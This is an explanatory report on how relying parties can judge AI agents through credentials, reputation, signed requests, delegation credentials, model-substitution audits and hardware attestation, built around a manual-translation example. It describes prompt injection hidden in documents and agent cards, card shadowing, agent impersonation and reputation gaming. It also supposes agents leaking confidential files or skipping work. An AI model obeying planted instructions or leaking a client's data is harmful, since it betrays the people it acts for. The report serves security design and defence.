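# Trust signals for AI agents: verification, disclosure and reputation that can be gamed

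## What a trust signal is and why AI agents are hard to vouch for

A trust signal is observable evidence about an AI agent that helps someone judge whether the agent is trustworthy. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, messaging or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Trust signals include a verified company name, a test certificate and a customer rating. They matter most where agents deal with strangers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect a company's agents to meet more counterparties the company does not know as suppliers and customers deploy their own agents. Some of these encounters will be on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

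Suppose a small manufacturer needs a Portuguese translation of a German product manual and leaves the purchase to its agent. The buyer's agent searches a public directory and finds five agents that offer the service, none of which it has dealt with before. Their prices are close and their self-descriptions are nearly identical. The manual contains specifications of a product not yet on sale, so a bad choice could harm the manufacturer much more than a clumsy translation would. The buyer's agent is the relying party, meaning the person, service or agent that must decide whether to trust.

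### Trust, trustworthiness and the evidence between them

Trust is an attitude of the relying party. Following the philosophical literature, *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) treats it as an expectation that another party is both able and willing to do a particular task, held by someone who stands to lose if the expectation is wrong. Trust is specific to the task, so the manufacturer may trust an agent to translate but not to pay invoices. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely whether it deserves that expectation. A buyer can trust a fraud or turn away an excellent newcomer. Before the work begins, the buyer's agent cannot observe trustworthiness, only trust signals. A signal is useful to the extent that it leads the buyer to trust the agents that deserve it and pass over the others.

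The amount of evidence needed to trust an agent depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for a given task. A rating that is good enough for translating a restaurant menu might not be enough for translating a manual full of unreleased specifications.

"Trustworthy" is also too coarse a word to check directly. For the translation job it comes down to four questions.

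- Is the agent competent? Reid and colleagues describe the capabilities of current agents as "jagged", very strong in some domains and weak in others, and note that agents fabricate answers and misstate their own confidence. Fluent marketing copy is therefore weak evidence that an agent will get a table of torque settings right.
- Does it pursue the task the buyer set? A capable agent might skip chapters to save computing costs, or pass the specifications to a competitor. Its principal may have set it up to do so, or its training may have left it with aims that differ from its instructions.
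- Can outsiders hijack it? The best-known method is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material an agent reads and the agent follows that text as if it were a legitimate instruction.
- Will someone answer for harm? In the blog post *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, sphelps reports that regulators increasingly want to trace an agent to whoever built it, whoever authorised it and whoever is accountable for its misconduct.

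A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A well-known, wealthy firm may run an agent that is easily hijacked by hidden instructions, and an anonymous agent may translate well. Customer ratings mostly reflect what customers can see. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that when an agent leaks private data, the leak may be hard to trace to it, so its reputation would take time to fall.

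### Six grounds for relying on an agent

Hu and Rong sort the ways agent protocols establish trust into six models, which they call brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. The table applies them to the translation job.

| Model | What the relying party goes by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A statement about the agent that an issuer has signed and others can check | An auditing firm's signed certificate that the agent passed a translation test in March |
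| Claim | The agent's description of itself, with nobody else behind it | A profile that lists technical German among the agent's skills |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did or which software it runs | A report, signed by the server's own hardware, that identifies the program running there |
| Stake | Money or another asset that the principal forfeits if the agent misbehaves | A $500 deposit in the marketplace's hands |
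| Reputation | A summary of what others report about the agent's past conduct | An average of 4.8 stars from 300 customers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | A closed workspace without internet access, where the agent sees one chapter at a time |

A brief, which most of the field calls a credential, differs from a claim in that someone else has signed it. Claims are common because agents need them to find each other. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file with its identity, skills and service addresses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* classes these cards as self-claims and raises the question of who vouches for their accuracy. Signing the card and sending it over a secure channel shows that nobody altered it on the way, but its contents may still be false.

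The stronger-sounding models have gaps too. A proof can establish that an agent ran a program faithfully, but the program itself may be harmful. A stake deters a principal from cheating only if the deposit is worth more than the gain and somebody detects the cheating. Reputation lags behind conduct, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* observes that an agent can inflate it by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Hu and Rong conclude from weaknesses like these that no single mechanism suffices, and they recommend combinations in which proof and stake guard the actions that could do the most damage. Their judgement, based on comparing protocol designs and known attacks, seems reasonable, though it does not show how much each mechanism adds. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a trust protocol for agents, cites their classification among the work closest to its own.

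Constraint does not really belong with the other five. Their table calls it "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it". If the buyer's agent confines the translator to a closed workspace, a dishonest translator can do less harm, but the buyer still does not know whether the translator is dishonest. The workspace also does not help the buyer choose among the five candidates, because it would contain any of them equally well. Limits on permissions reduce the harm a relying party risks when the evidence leaves it in doubt, and in practice it will often set them according to the evidence it has.

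### Spence's condition for an informative signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) offers a reason to believe a certificate or a rating. It considers an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are and pays more to those with more education. The education does not have to teach anything useful, but productive people must be able to acquire it with less money, time or strain than others. If it took the same from everyone, they would all make the same choice, and the employer could not use education to tell them apart.

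His example has two groups of applicants, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with a productivity of 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer sets a required level, *r*, and pays 2 to anyone who reaches it and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants skip the education if 1 > 2 − *r*, or *r* > 1, and more productive applicants get it if 2 − *r*/2 > 1, or *r* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, while both groups would meet a lower one and neither would meet a higher one.

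Applied to agents, the condition reads:

cost to a trustworthy agent < benefit of the signal < cost to an untrustworthy agent

Suppose a certificate from a demanding translation test brings its holder $50 in extra business. A good translation agent can pass the test for $10, but a bad one would have to spend $80 to fake a pass, perhaps by secretly paying a human to take it. The good agent takes the test because it comes out $40 ahead, and the bad agent doesn't because it would lose $30. If three of the five candidates are good, the buyer's agent has a 60% chance of getting a good one by picking at random. If it picks only from certificate holders, the chance is 100%.

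If faking a certificate costs less than one cent, a bad agent gains almost the full $50 from a forgery, so all five candidates have a certificate and the buyer is back at 60%. The good agents have still spent their $10. Once buyers notice, they stop paying extra for certificates, and the good agents lose their reason to take the test. A cost this low is plausible. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated that the median cost of fabricating or destroying an agent's reputation was below one cent on two of the three blockchains they studied.

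Spence's condition also explains how a deposit can be evidence as well as compensation. Posting a deposit costs little for a principal who expects the agent to behave and the money to be returned, but a lot for one who plans to cheat and expects to be caught. The condition applies to one quality at a time. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because one ability may make it easier to acquire while another makes no difference. For example, a translation test that is easy only for competent agents may be just as easy for a competent agent that leaks everything it reads as for one that keeps it confidential.

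Human freelancers' job proposals are a real example of a signal that suddenly became easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, where employers post short, mostly remote jobs, applicants used to write each proposal by hand. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job post. Before large language models were widely used, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards this effect fell sharply, and among applicants who were hired, tailoring no longer predicted whether they completed the job.

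The platform launched its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than 5 million applications from the months around the launch and found that the correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters that applicants wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which.

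Employers turned instead to the platform's reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Those scores may have been a poor guide to ability, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' observable characteristics, including reputation, had accounted for only about 3% of the variation in it. They also estimated a model on data from before the change and used it to simulate the market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied the market after the launch and found no evidence of a shift in overall hiring, job completion or pay. The two results are compatible, because a market can fill as many jobs as before with less able workers, but the damage to the quality of hiring is so far an estimate.

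### How agents differ from human sellers

Job applicants in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to care about a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on signals that are expensive or difficult to acquire. An AI agent can also lack a reason to protect its reputation, because its principal can abandon the identity that the reputation is attached to.

A freelancer has one body, a legal name and limited working hours, while a new identity for an agent may take only a cryptographic key and a small fee. This makes two old tricks much easier: secretly controlling many identities and presenting them as independent (Sybil identities), and dropping an identity with a bad record to return under a new one (whitewashing). Xiong and colleagues studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and counted more than 170,000 registered agents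 on three blockchains within about three and a half months of the standard's launch. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 of them, nearly half of that chain's total. Depending on the chain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file with at least one service address. A name in such a registry is therefore very weak evidence that a working agent exists, though many of the empty entries are probably placeholders for projects that never started rather than frauds.

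A principal can run thousands of copies of one agent, each under its own name, and spread the cost of faking a signal across them. In the certificate example, faking a pass cost $80, which kept bad agents out because a certificate was worth only $50. If one fake pass can serve a thousand copies, the cost per copy is eight cents. A thousand copies can also take a thousand jobs in one afternoon, whereas a human cheat can take only a limited number before the first complaint appears. Copying does help buyers in one way, because a tester can put identical copies of an agent through hundreds of trial jobs at once, which nobody can do with a human translator.

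But those trials describe a particular piece of software, and the software behind a name can change overnight. An agent consists of a language model and the programs that connect it to tools, memory and the outside world. Its principal can swap the model for a cheaper one and keep the name, the card and all 300 ratings. The principal can also change, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer along with its feedback history. Spence distinguished signals, which an applicant can alter, from fixed indices such as age. A buyer who meets an agent over the internet sees almost no indices.

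Even when the model and the principal stay the same, an agent's conduct depends on the text it has just read. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways language models are unreliable. Hu and Rong add that a counterpart can nudge an agent with a good reputation, step by step over a conversation, into acting against its own record. Suppose someone has hidden a sentence in the German manual telling the reader to send the whole file to an outside address. A human translator would translate the sentence, or perhaps ask the client about it, but an AI translator might obey it. The agent's 300 satisfied customers presumably sent it ordinary manuals, so their ratings carry almost no information about what it will do with this one.

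## Verifying who an agent is and who answers for it

After the buyer's agent hires a translator, the manufacturer's file server gets a request for the first chapter of the manual from a sender claiming to be the translation agent that won the job. The server is the relying party, and it has to verify the claim before it releases unpublished specifications. The word "identity" can refer to at least four different things that the sender might prove.

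- Control of a key. The sender holds the same secret cryptographic key as the party that agreed the price yesterday, whoever that party is.
- Control of a domain name. The key belongs to whoever runs translator.example. A fraudster can still register translat0r.example for a few dollars and prove control of that.
- Membership of a known product or company. The request comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, and not from a program imitating it.
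- A link to an accountable principal. A registered company or a named person answers for what this agent does.

An agent can prove which platform it runs on without proving who directs it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a directory of "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines these as agents that an end user generally directs, but whose platform signs their requests. If a freelancer in Lisbon runs her translation business through such an agent, the signature identifies the platform but not her.

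### Checking one request

All the designs in this section rest on digital signatures. The agent's operator generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The agent computes a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and nobody can feasibly produce such a signature without the private key.

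Web Bot Auth applies this to web requests. Meunier and Major (2026) describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The procedure for the file request has five steps.

1. The agent signs the request. It attaches the signature, a creation time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of its key and the web address where its operator publishes keys. This step alone rules out nothing, because any sender can attach a signature and name any address.
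2. The server downloads the list of public keys from translator.example over an encrypted connection and looks for the fingerprint. This rules out an impostor who names that domain but uses a key its owner never published.
3. The server checks the signature against the key. This rules out a sender who does not hold the private key, and any change to the signed parts after signing.
4. The server compares the creation and expiry times with its clock. This rules out a genuine request that somebody recorded last month and is sending again.
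5. The server checks whether the operator has withdrawn the key. This rules out a thief using a key that the operator knows to be stolen.

The server can also get the key from a certificate, in which an authority has signed a statement that the key belongs to a certain name, or through a registry that lists the addresses where agents publish their keys. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes a registry format that Cloudflare announced in October 2025. In both cases, the server depends on the honesty and care of whoever runs the authority or the registry.

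The second step is unsafe if the server remembers keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker can first introduce himself under his own domain, then send a request that names translator.example but is signed with his own key. The server finds that key in its memory, verifies the signature and attributes the request to the translator. The translator cannot detect this, because the server never contacts translator.example. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to store each key together with the address that supplied it.

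A signature can also be reused until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows an example OpenAI request whose signature expires one hour after its creation. The minimum signature under the draft covers the name of the website but not the page or the content of the request, so someone who copies it from a log could use it to request a different page from the same server. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path and a digest of the content. It can add a nonce, a number that the server accepts only once, but the draft lets each website decide whether to enforce nonces.

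For the last step, Web Bot Auth has no real revocation mechanism. An operator can only remove a key from its published list and wait for servers to download the list again. Suppose a thief copies the translator's private key, and the translator removes the key at 10:00 on Monday. The file server last downloaded the list at 9:55 and may keep it for 24 hours, as in Meunier and Major's example. The thief can pose as the translator there until 9:55 on Tuesday.

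If translator.example does not respond, the server gets no information about the sender. Meunier and Major recommend that servers record such a request as "unverified", rather than "verified" or "invalid", and keep any keys they already hold for that domain. Otherwise an outage at the translator would cancel all its keys.

### What the main designs bind together

Each design ties one thing to another, and the relying party learns only about that tie.

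| Design | What it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | An agent's description of itself to a key | In version 1.0 of A2A; signing is optional |
| Web Bot Auth | A web request to a key published at a web address | IETF working-group draft, already in use |
| Agent Name Service | An agent's name to a domain, a certificate and an entry in a public log | Draft, with software to try |
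| Verifiable credential | Claims about someone or something to the issuer that signed them | Finished web standard |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | A registered organisation to keys that it or its representatives control | In use for organisations; newer for agents |

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the buyer's agent gets the translator's service address and login requirements from its agent card, so a false card can be enough for an attacker to steal the manual. Cards still don't have to be signed, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes two attacks from earlier security research. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the service address. In context poisoning, the attacker puts a prompt injection in the card's descriptions.

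To sign a card, the operator first converts it to a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that two copies with the same content give the same signature. If an attacker changes the service address, the old signature no longer matches, but the attacker can sign the altered card with their own key and point it to their own list of keys, and the new signature will be mathematically valid. Ghumare concludes that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key deserves any work. The client needs its own policy for that, which according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* covers which issuers it accepts, how it obtains their keys and what happens after a revocation. Signing also doesn't protect against context poisoning by the card's own publisher.

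Web Bot Auth uses the address where an operator's keys are kept as the identifier, so websites still recognise the operator after it replaces its keys. The address identifies the domain's operator only if the key list is at the one location reserved for it. A list elsewhere on a hosting service could belong to any of the service's customers. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients who want to be recognised, so they do not try to prevent whitewashing.

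Companies began implementing the standard before it was final. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, in August 2026 OpenAI was signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were verifying signatures. Cloudflare's technical documentation, *Web Bot Auth*, explains how operators can join. The IETF working group published its own version of the draft on 1 September.

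The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives an agent a name built on a domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes how ANS connects domain names, certificates and transparency records. A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove them. Each registration produces a receipt that others can use to confirm that the entry is in the log. If a careless or corrupt authority registers an agent under translator.example without permission, the domain's owner can find the entry and object. The log does not prevent such a registration, and it exposes one only if somebody checks the log. The "v1.0.0" in the name is a label and does not prove which software is running.

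None of these three designs provides much information about the company behind a domain, but verifiable credentials can. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published version 2.0 of its data model for them in 2025. The holder keeps the credential and presents it to relying parties. If the credential identifies the holder's key, a relying party can also ask the holder to sign a fresh random number with that key, which someone who has only copied the credential can't do.

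The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) is a credential for organisations. It builds on the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) authorises issuers, which check companies and give them credentials. A company can then issue credentials to the people who act for it. Anyone relying on one of these credentials follows the signatures back to GLEIF. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports on a GLEIF paper that applies the model to payments by agents. Of the designs here, the vLEI most directly addresses who will answer for harm. However, a small business or a private person may have no such identifier, and a shell company with no assets may be able to get one.

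### Delegation

The translator must also check whether the agent has permission to buy. If an agent claiming to buy for the manufacturer places a $380 order without permission, the manufacturer may refuse to pay. Even perfect proof of the agent's identity would not show that it had permission. For that, the translator needs a delegation credential, in which the principal states what the agent may do. The manufacturer's credential might allow the holder of a specific key to buy one Portuguese translation of the manual, for at most $400, until 31 October.

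The translator checks that the order was signed with the key named in the credential. It then checks that the manufacturer signed the credential, using a vLEI or the manufacturer's domain to find the public key. Finally, it checks that the order meets the terms and that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the credential. The job is a Portuguese translation, the $380 price is below the $400 limit, and the date is in October. If every check passes, the translator can later prove to a court or a payment company that the manufacturer authorised a purchase of this kind.

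Suppose instead that the manufacturer has an account on a translation marketplace and gives its agent the account's API key, which is a long password for programs. The marketplace could not tell the agent from an employee or a thief who found the key in a log file. The key contains no task, limit or date. The marketplace can store a spending limit for the key in its own database, but nobody else can check that limit. The marketplace also knows the key, so it could have written the order itself, and neither side could prove in a dispute where the order came from. Meunier and Major forbid shared secret keys in Web Bot Auth partly for this reason.

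A delegation credential cannot show a seller how much the agent has already spent elsewhere. If the agent orders a $380 translation from each of two sellers in the same afternoon, both will see a valid credential and an order under $400. The manufacturer therefore needs someone, such as its payment provider, to keep a running total. The credential also cannot show that the manufacturer wants a particular purchase. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction in a web page can place a useless order within its limits.

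Delegation becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. If the translation agent passes the glossary to a specialist, the specialist needs its own credential, with powers no wider than those of the translation agent. Web Bot Auth does not provide such a credential. In Meunier and Major's example, an agent fetches a page through a remote browser. Both can sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

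A2A partly handles cases where an agent needs additional permission midway through a task. The agent can pause the task and ask for a credential or a human's approval, and its client can pass the request up to its own client. Ghumare points out that pausing grants no authority and that approval for one step does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. He also advises sending the credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent in the messages.

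### How often false identities get through

Most methods of verifying agents are new, and many websites still rely on the name a visitor gives. Every web request can carry a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program sending it, and anyone can copy one. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that the company sent requests to 698,214 websites under a copied ChatGPT string, and that 79.7% of the sites let the request through while 17.8% blocked or challenged it. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that this agent uses, so the sites could have detected the fake by checking the sender's address.

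DataDome, which sells bot protection, concludes that nearly 80% of websites cannot tell a legitimate agent from an impostor, but its test does not show this. DataDome reports no comparison request under a different name, so the results don't distinguish sites that the false name deceived from sites that admit everyone. A shop with a public catalogue may have no reason to turn away ChatGPT or anyone imitating it. Some of the 17.8% may also block all AI agents, including genuine ones, in which case even fewer sites detected the fake. The result is good evidence that sites rarely stop a visitor that copies an agent's name, but weak evidence of how many gave it anything they would have refused an unknown visitor.

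Impersonation does happen. DataDome investigated a surge of apparent ChatGPT visitors and found scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. They made 22 requests per second, and one session opened 109 product pages in five seconds. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* reports that DataDome counted 16.4 million requests impersonating a Meta crawler and 7.9 million impersonating ChatGPT.

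These are large numbers, but they are a small share of the traffic. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of impersonation, and DataDome classed nearly 2.4% of the requests in its name as fraudulent. By DataDome's figures, a request under a well-known agent's name is usually genuine, although the figures leave out any fakes that DataDome failed to detect. The share of fakes would rise if websites gave well-known agents more privileges, because impersonators would have more to gain.

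### The case for agent IDs and the cost to privacy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, down to a single chat session, with the associated information available to those who deal with them. Aircraft already have identifiers that distinguish one Boeing 747 from another and lead to its records. Identifiers for AI systems would help people who need information about a system and have no way to get it, such as a user who wants to know whether it has a safety certificate, an investigator who doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, or someone who sees it malfunction and doesn't know whom to ask to shut it down. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest where a system can have a large impact, for example when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

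Their proposal is finer-grained than the signatures now in use. A signature from ChatGPT's web address does not distinguish one user's session from millions of others, so a victim has to ask OpenAI which session caused the harm.

The same vagueness helps users who want to stay private. If every agent carried its own permanent identifier, the companies it visited could combine their records of it. The manufacturer's agent might ask five translators for a quote and a Lisbon law firm about import rules, and anyone who linked these requests could guess that a product launch in Portugal was coming. For a private person, the same kind of record could reveal an illness or a job search. A central lookup creates another record, because if each relying party asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer learns where the agent has been.

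Meunier and Major recommend that a key stand for a role or a company, since a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. They also recommend avoiding long-lived key identifiers where possible. But changing keys does little for privacy in their design, because the web address stays the same so that websites can recognise the agent. They acknowledge this and advise agents that do not want to identify themselves to use another protocol.

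The main technical response is selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a credential reveal some of its claims and hide the rest. In a common version, the issuer combines each claim *c* with a random number *s* to compute a hash *h* = H(*s*, *c*), a short code that nobody can turn back into the claim. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To reveal one claim, the holder hands over *c* and *s*, and the relying party recomputes *h* and checks that it is in the signed list. Without the random number, the relying party could guess a hidden claim by hashing every likely value.

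Selective disclosure would help the manufacturer bargain. If its agent shows a translator a $400 spending limit, the translator has good reason to quote $399. The manufacturer could instead sign separate claims for "at least $100", "at least $200" and so on, and the agent would reveal only the one it needs to cover the price. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual submission to the IETF, proposes selective disclosure for A2A agent cards. It has much less standing than the Web Bot Auth draft and was due to expire on 1 September 2026.

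An agent that hides claims can still be tracked, because two translators who receive the same credential can match the issuer's signature on it. The manufacturer can prevent this by issuing many copies with different random numbers and using each one once, or by using newer signature schemes that produce a different proof every time. To avoid a central lookup, the issuer can publish one long list of withdrawn credentials. Relying parties download the whole list, so the issuer cannot tell which credential they are checking. These methods also make it harder to find the principal after an incident, unless somebody keeps a record that links the credentials to a name and reveals it only under agreed conditions.

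### Correctly identified agents that misbehave

DataDome also describes attacks sent through the real infrastructure of well-known companies. Attackers used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, which passes unauthorized commands to a website's database. They used Perplexity's for reflected cross-site scripting, which makes a website send malicious code to a visitor's browser, and Meta's crawler to scan sites for weaknesses. All of these requests would have passed an identity check, because they did come from those companies' systems.

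The same could happen with the manual. The file server might confirm that the request came from translator.example, that the domain belongs to a registered company in Lisbon and that the company authorised its agent to collect the file. The company could still sell the specifications to a competitor. If the manufacturer found out about the leak and could trace it, it could use the company's verified name to sue. The checks also wouldn't show whether the agent's model had changed.

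## Proving what software an agent is running

The translation company tells customers that its agent runs a particular large language model and deletes every file after each job. Both promises matter to the manufacturer because a weaker model would make more mistakes in the torque settings and a forgotten copy of the manual could leak. But the manufacturer sees only the translated text. If the company rents the model over the internet from another firm, it may not know which model it is using either.

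### Model substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines model substitution, in which a provider secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another developer, or a quantized copy of the advertised model, which stores the weights (the numbers learned in training) less precisely and so needs less memory. Providers can save money this way because large models are expensive to run. Some may reroute requests only because the advertised model is overloaded.

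Some evidence suggests that substitution happens in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in regions where the developers do not offer them. It audited 24 endpoints, each offering one model, at three popular services. The audit relied mainly on fingerprinting, which means sending a model carefully chosen prompts and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the three resellers.

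Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports but does not prove a claim about which model is running, and that poor answers can have causes other than model substitution. The resellers violate the developers' terms, so their failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary providers.

### What tests of the output can detect

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually give only their family and developer, and that an operator can often change the answer by instructing the model to give a different name. Classifiers trained on samples of text do better. In earlier work, they told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish models from their quantized copies, accuracy was around 50%, no better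 than chance.

Exams are not much help in detecting quantized copies either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantized copy scored 77.84%. A buyer might not care about such a small difference, although quantization could affect a model's safety in ways the exam does not measure. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

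A provider can also avoid detection by substituting only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a batch of answers with a batch from the genuine model. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get further by scoring each answer separately. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising the answer would be if that model had written it. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the score for an answer is:

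*z* = (total surprisal − surprisal the model expects) / standard deviation

If an answer has a surprisal of 260, and its expected surprisal under the model is 200 with a standard deviation of 15, then *z* = 4, which is very unusual for text the model wrote itself. Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, while substitution produces a few extreme scores. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set of tests, the auditor flagged a provider if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3.

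The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. With long answers, the test never detected it at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. Some heavily quantized models also passed when the answers were short. The researchers mixed the answers themselves, so these results do not show how the test would perform against a provider who knew about it and tried to evade it.

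The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so no one can independently test a model whose developer keeps its weights secret. Some providers return the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and Cai and colleagues found these more revealing than the text. But comparing the probabilities also requires a copy of the model, and a provider can stop returning them.

None of these tests can check the promise to delete files, because a translation reads the same whether or not the company keeps the original. They also cover only the requests an auditor sent last week, but the manufacturer wants to know what will happen to the first chapter today.

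### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gets its evidence from the machine rather than from the agent's output. It requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor and its memory that other software on the machine cannot read or change, even software the machine's owner controls. If the translation agent runs in such an area, the manufacturer's file server can check it as follows.

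1. The processor loads the agent's software into the protected area and computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and its configuration. Changing one character of the code would produce a different hash.
2. The file server sends a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number together with its attestation key.
4. The file server checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the chip maker, such as Intel or AMD.
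5. The file server checks that the random number is the one it sent and compares the measurement with a published reference value for the software it expects.

The random number stops the company from resending a report from a day when it was running the right software, and the certificate chain stops it from signing a false report with a key it made up. The company could still pass on a genuine report from one machine and translate the manual on another. To prevent this, the software can create an encryption key pair inside the protected area and have the hardware sign the public key as part of the report. The file server then encrypts the chapter with that key so that only the attested software can read it.

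The reference value matters as much as the signature. A hash shows that two programs are identical, but not what they do. Somebody has to read the code, confirm that it deletes each file, and publish that version's hash. Anyone can do this if the code is public. Otherwise the manufacturer has to rely on an auditor who has seen it. With a trustworthy reference value, attestation provides evidence for both of the company's promises. The manufacturer no longer has to trust the company to describe its software honestly, but it does have to trust the chip maker.

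### Extending attestation to GPUs

Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), which a report from the main processor does not cover by itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) analyses how NVIDIA's H100 GPU handles this. The H100's protected mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, a protected area on the main processor that can hold a whole operating system.

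Each GPU has a unique secret key built into the chip at the factory. The GPU derives an attestation key from this secret key and measurements of its firmware (the permanent software that controls the chip), then signs a report with the attestation key. A verifier in the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, so that tampered software on the machine cannot supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver and compares them with the measurements in the report.

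If everything matches, the verifier knows that the GPU is genuine and in the expected state, but not which language model it will run. To prove which model it runs, measured software in the confidential virtual machine has to hash the model's weights before loading them, and the main processor's report has to include the hash.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the connection between the two processors. The commands were encrypted, but some information about them was not. An attacker who controlled the machine might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing that information. The researchers could not fully assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps part of the software secret. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

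Protected mode no longer needs to be slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on the newer B200 GPU, it cut text output by about 1% to 3% in well-configured systems and by 30% to 40% in standard set-ups. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not measure how long attestation takes. However, Cai and colleagues had already found a loss of under 3% on a busy H100 server. They think the main obstacle is whether providers will install the hardware and offer attestation.

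### Attesting to how a model was trained or tested

Matching weights show that the company is using the model it named, but the manufacturer may know nothing about that model. Property attestation provides evidence of how it was produced or tested. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an operation in a protected environment and signs hashes of the operation, its inputs and its outputs. For a test, the hashes cover the model, the test questions and the score.

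One of their trials used a standard test of German–English translation. The translation company could use the same method to show that a model with a certain hash achieved a certain score, without revealing the weights. A second attestation could show that a model with the same hash translated the manual's first chapter. The manufacturer would need a trusted source for the hash of the test questions. The attestations would not show whether a good score predicts a good translation of this manual.

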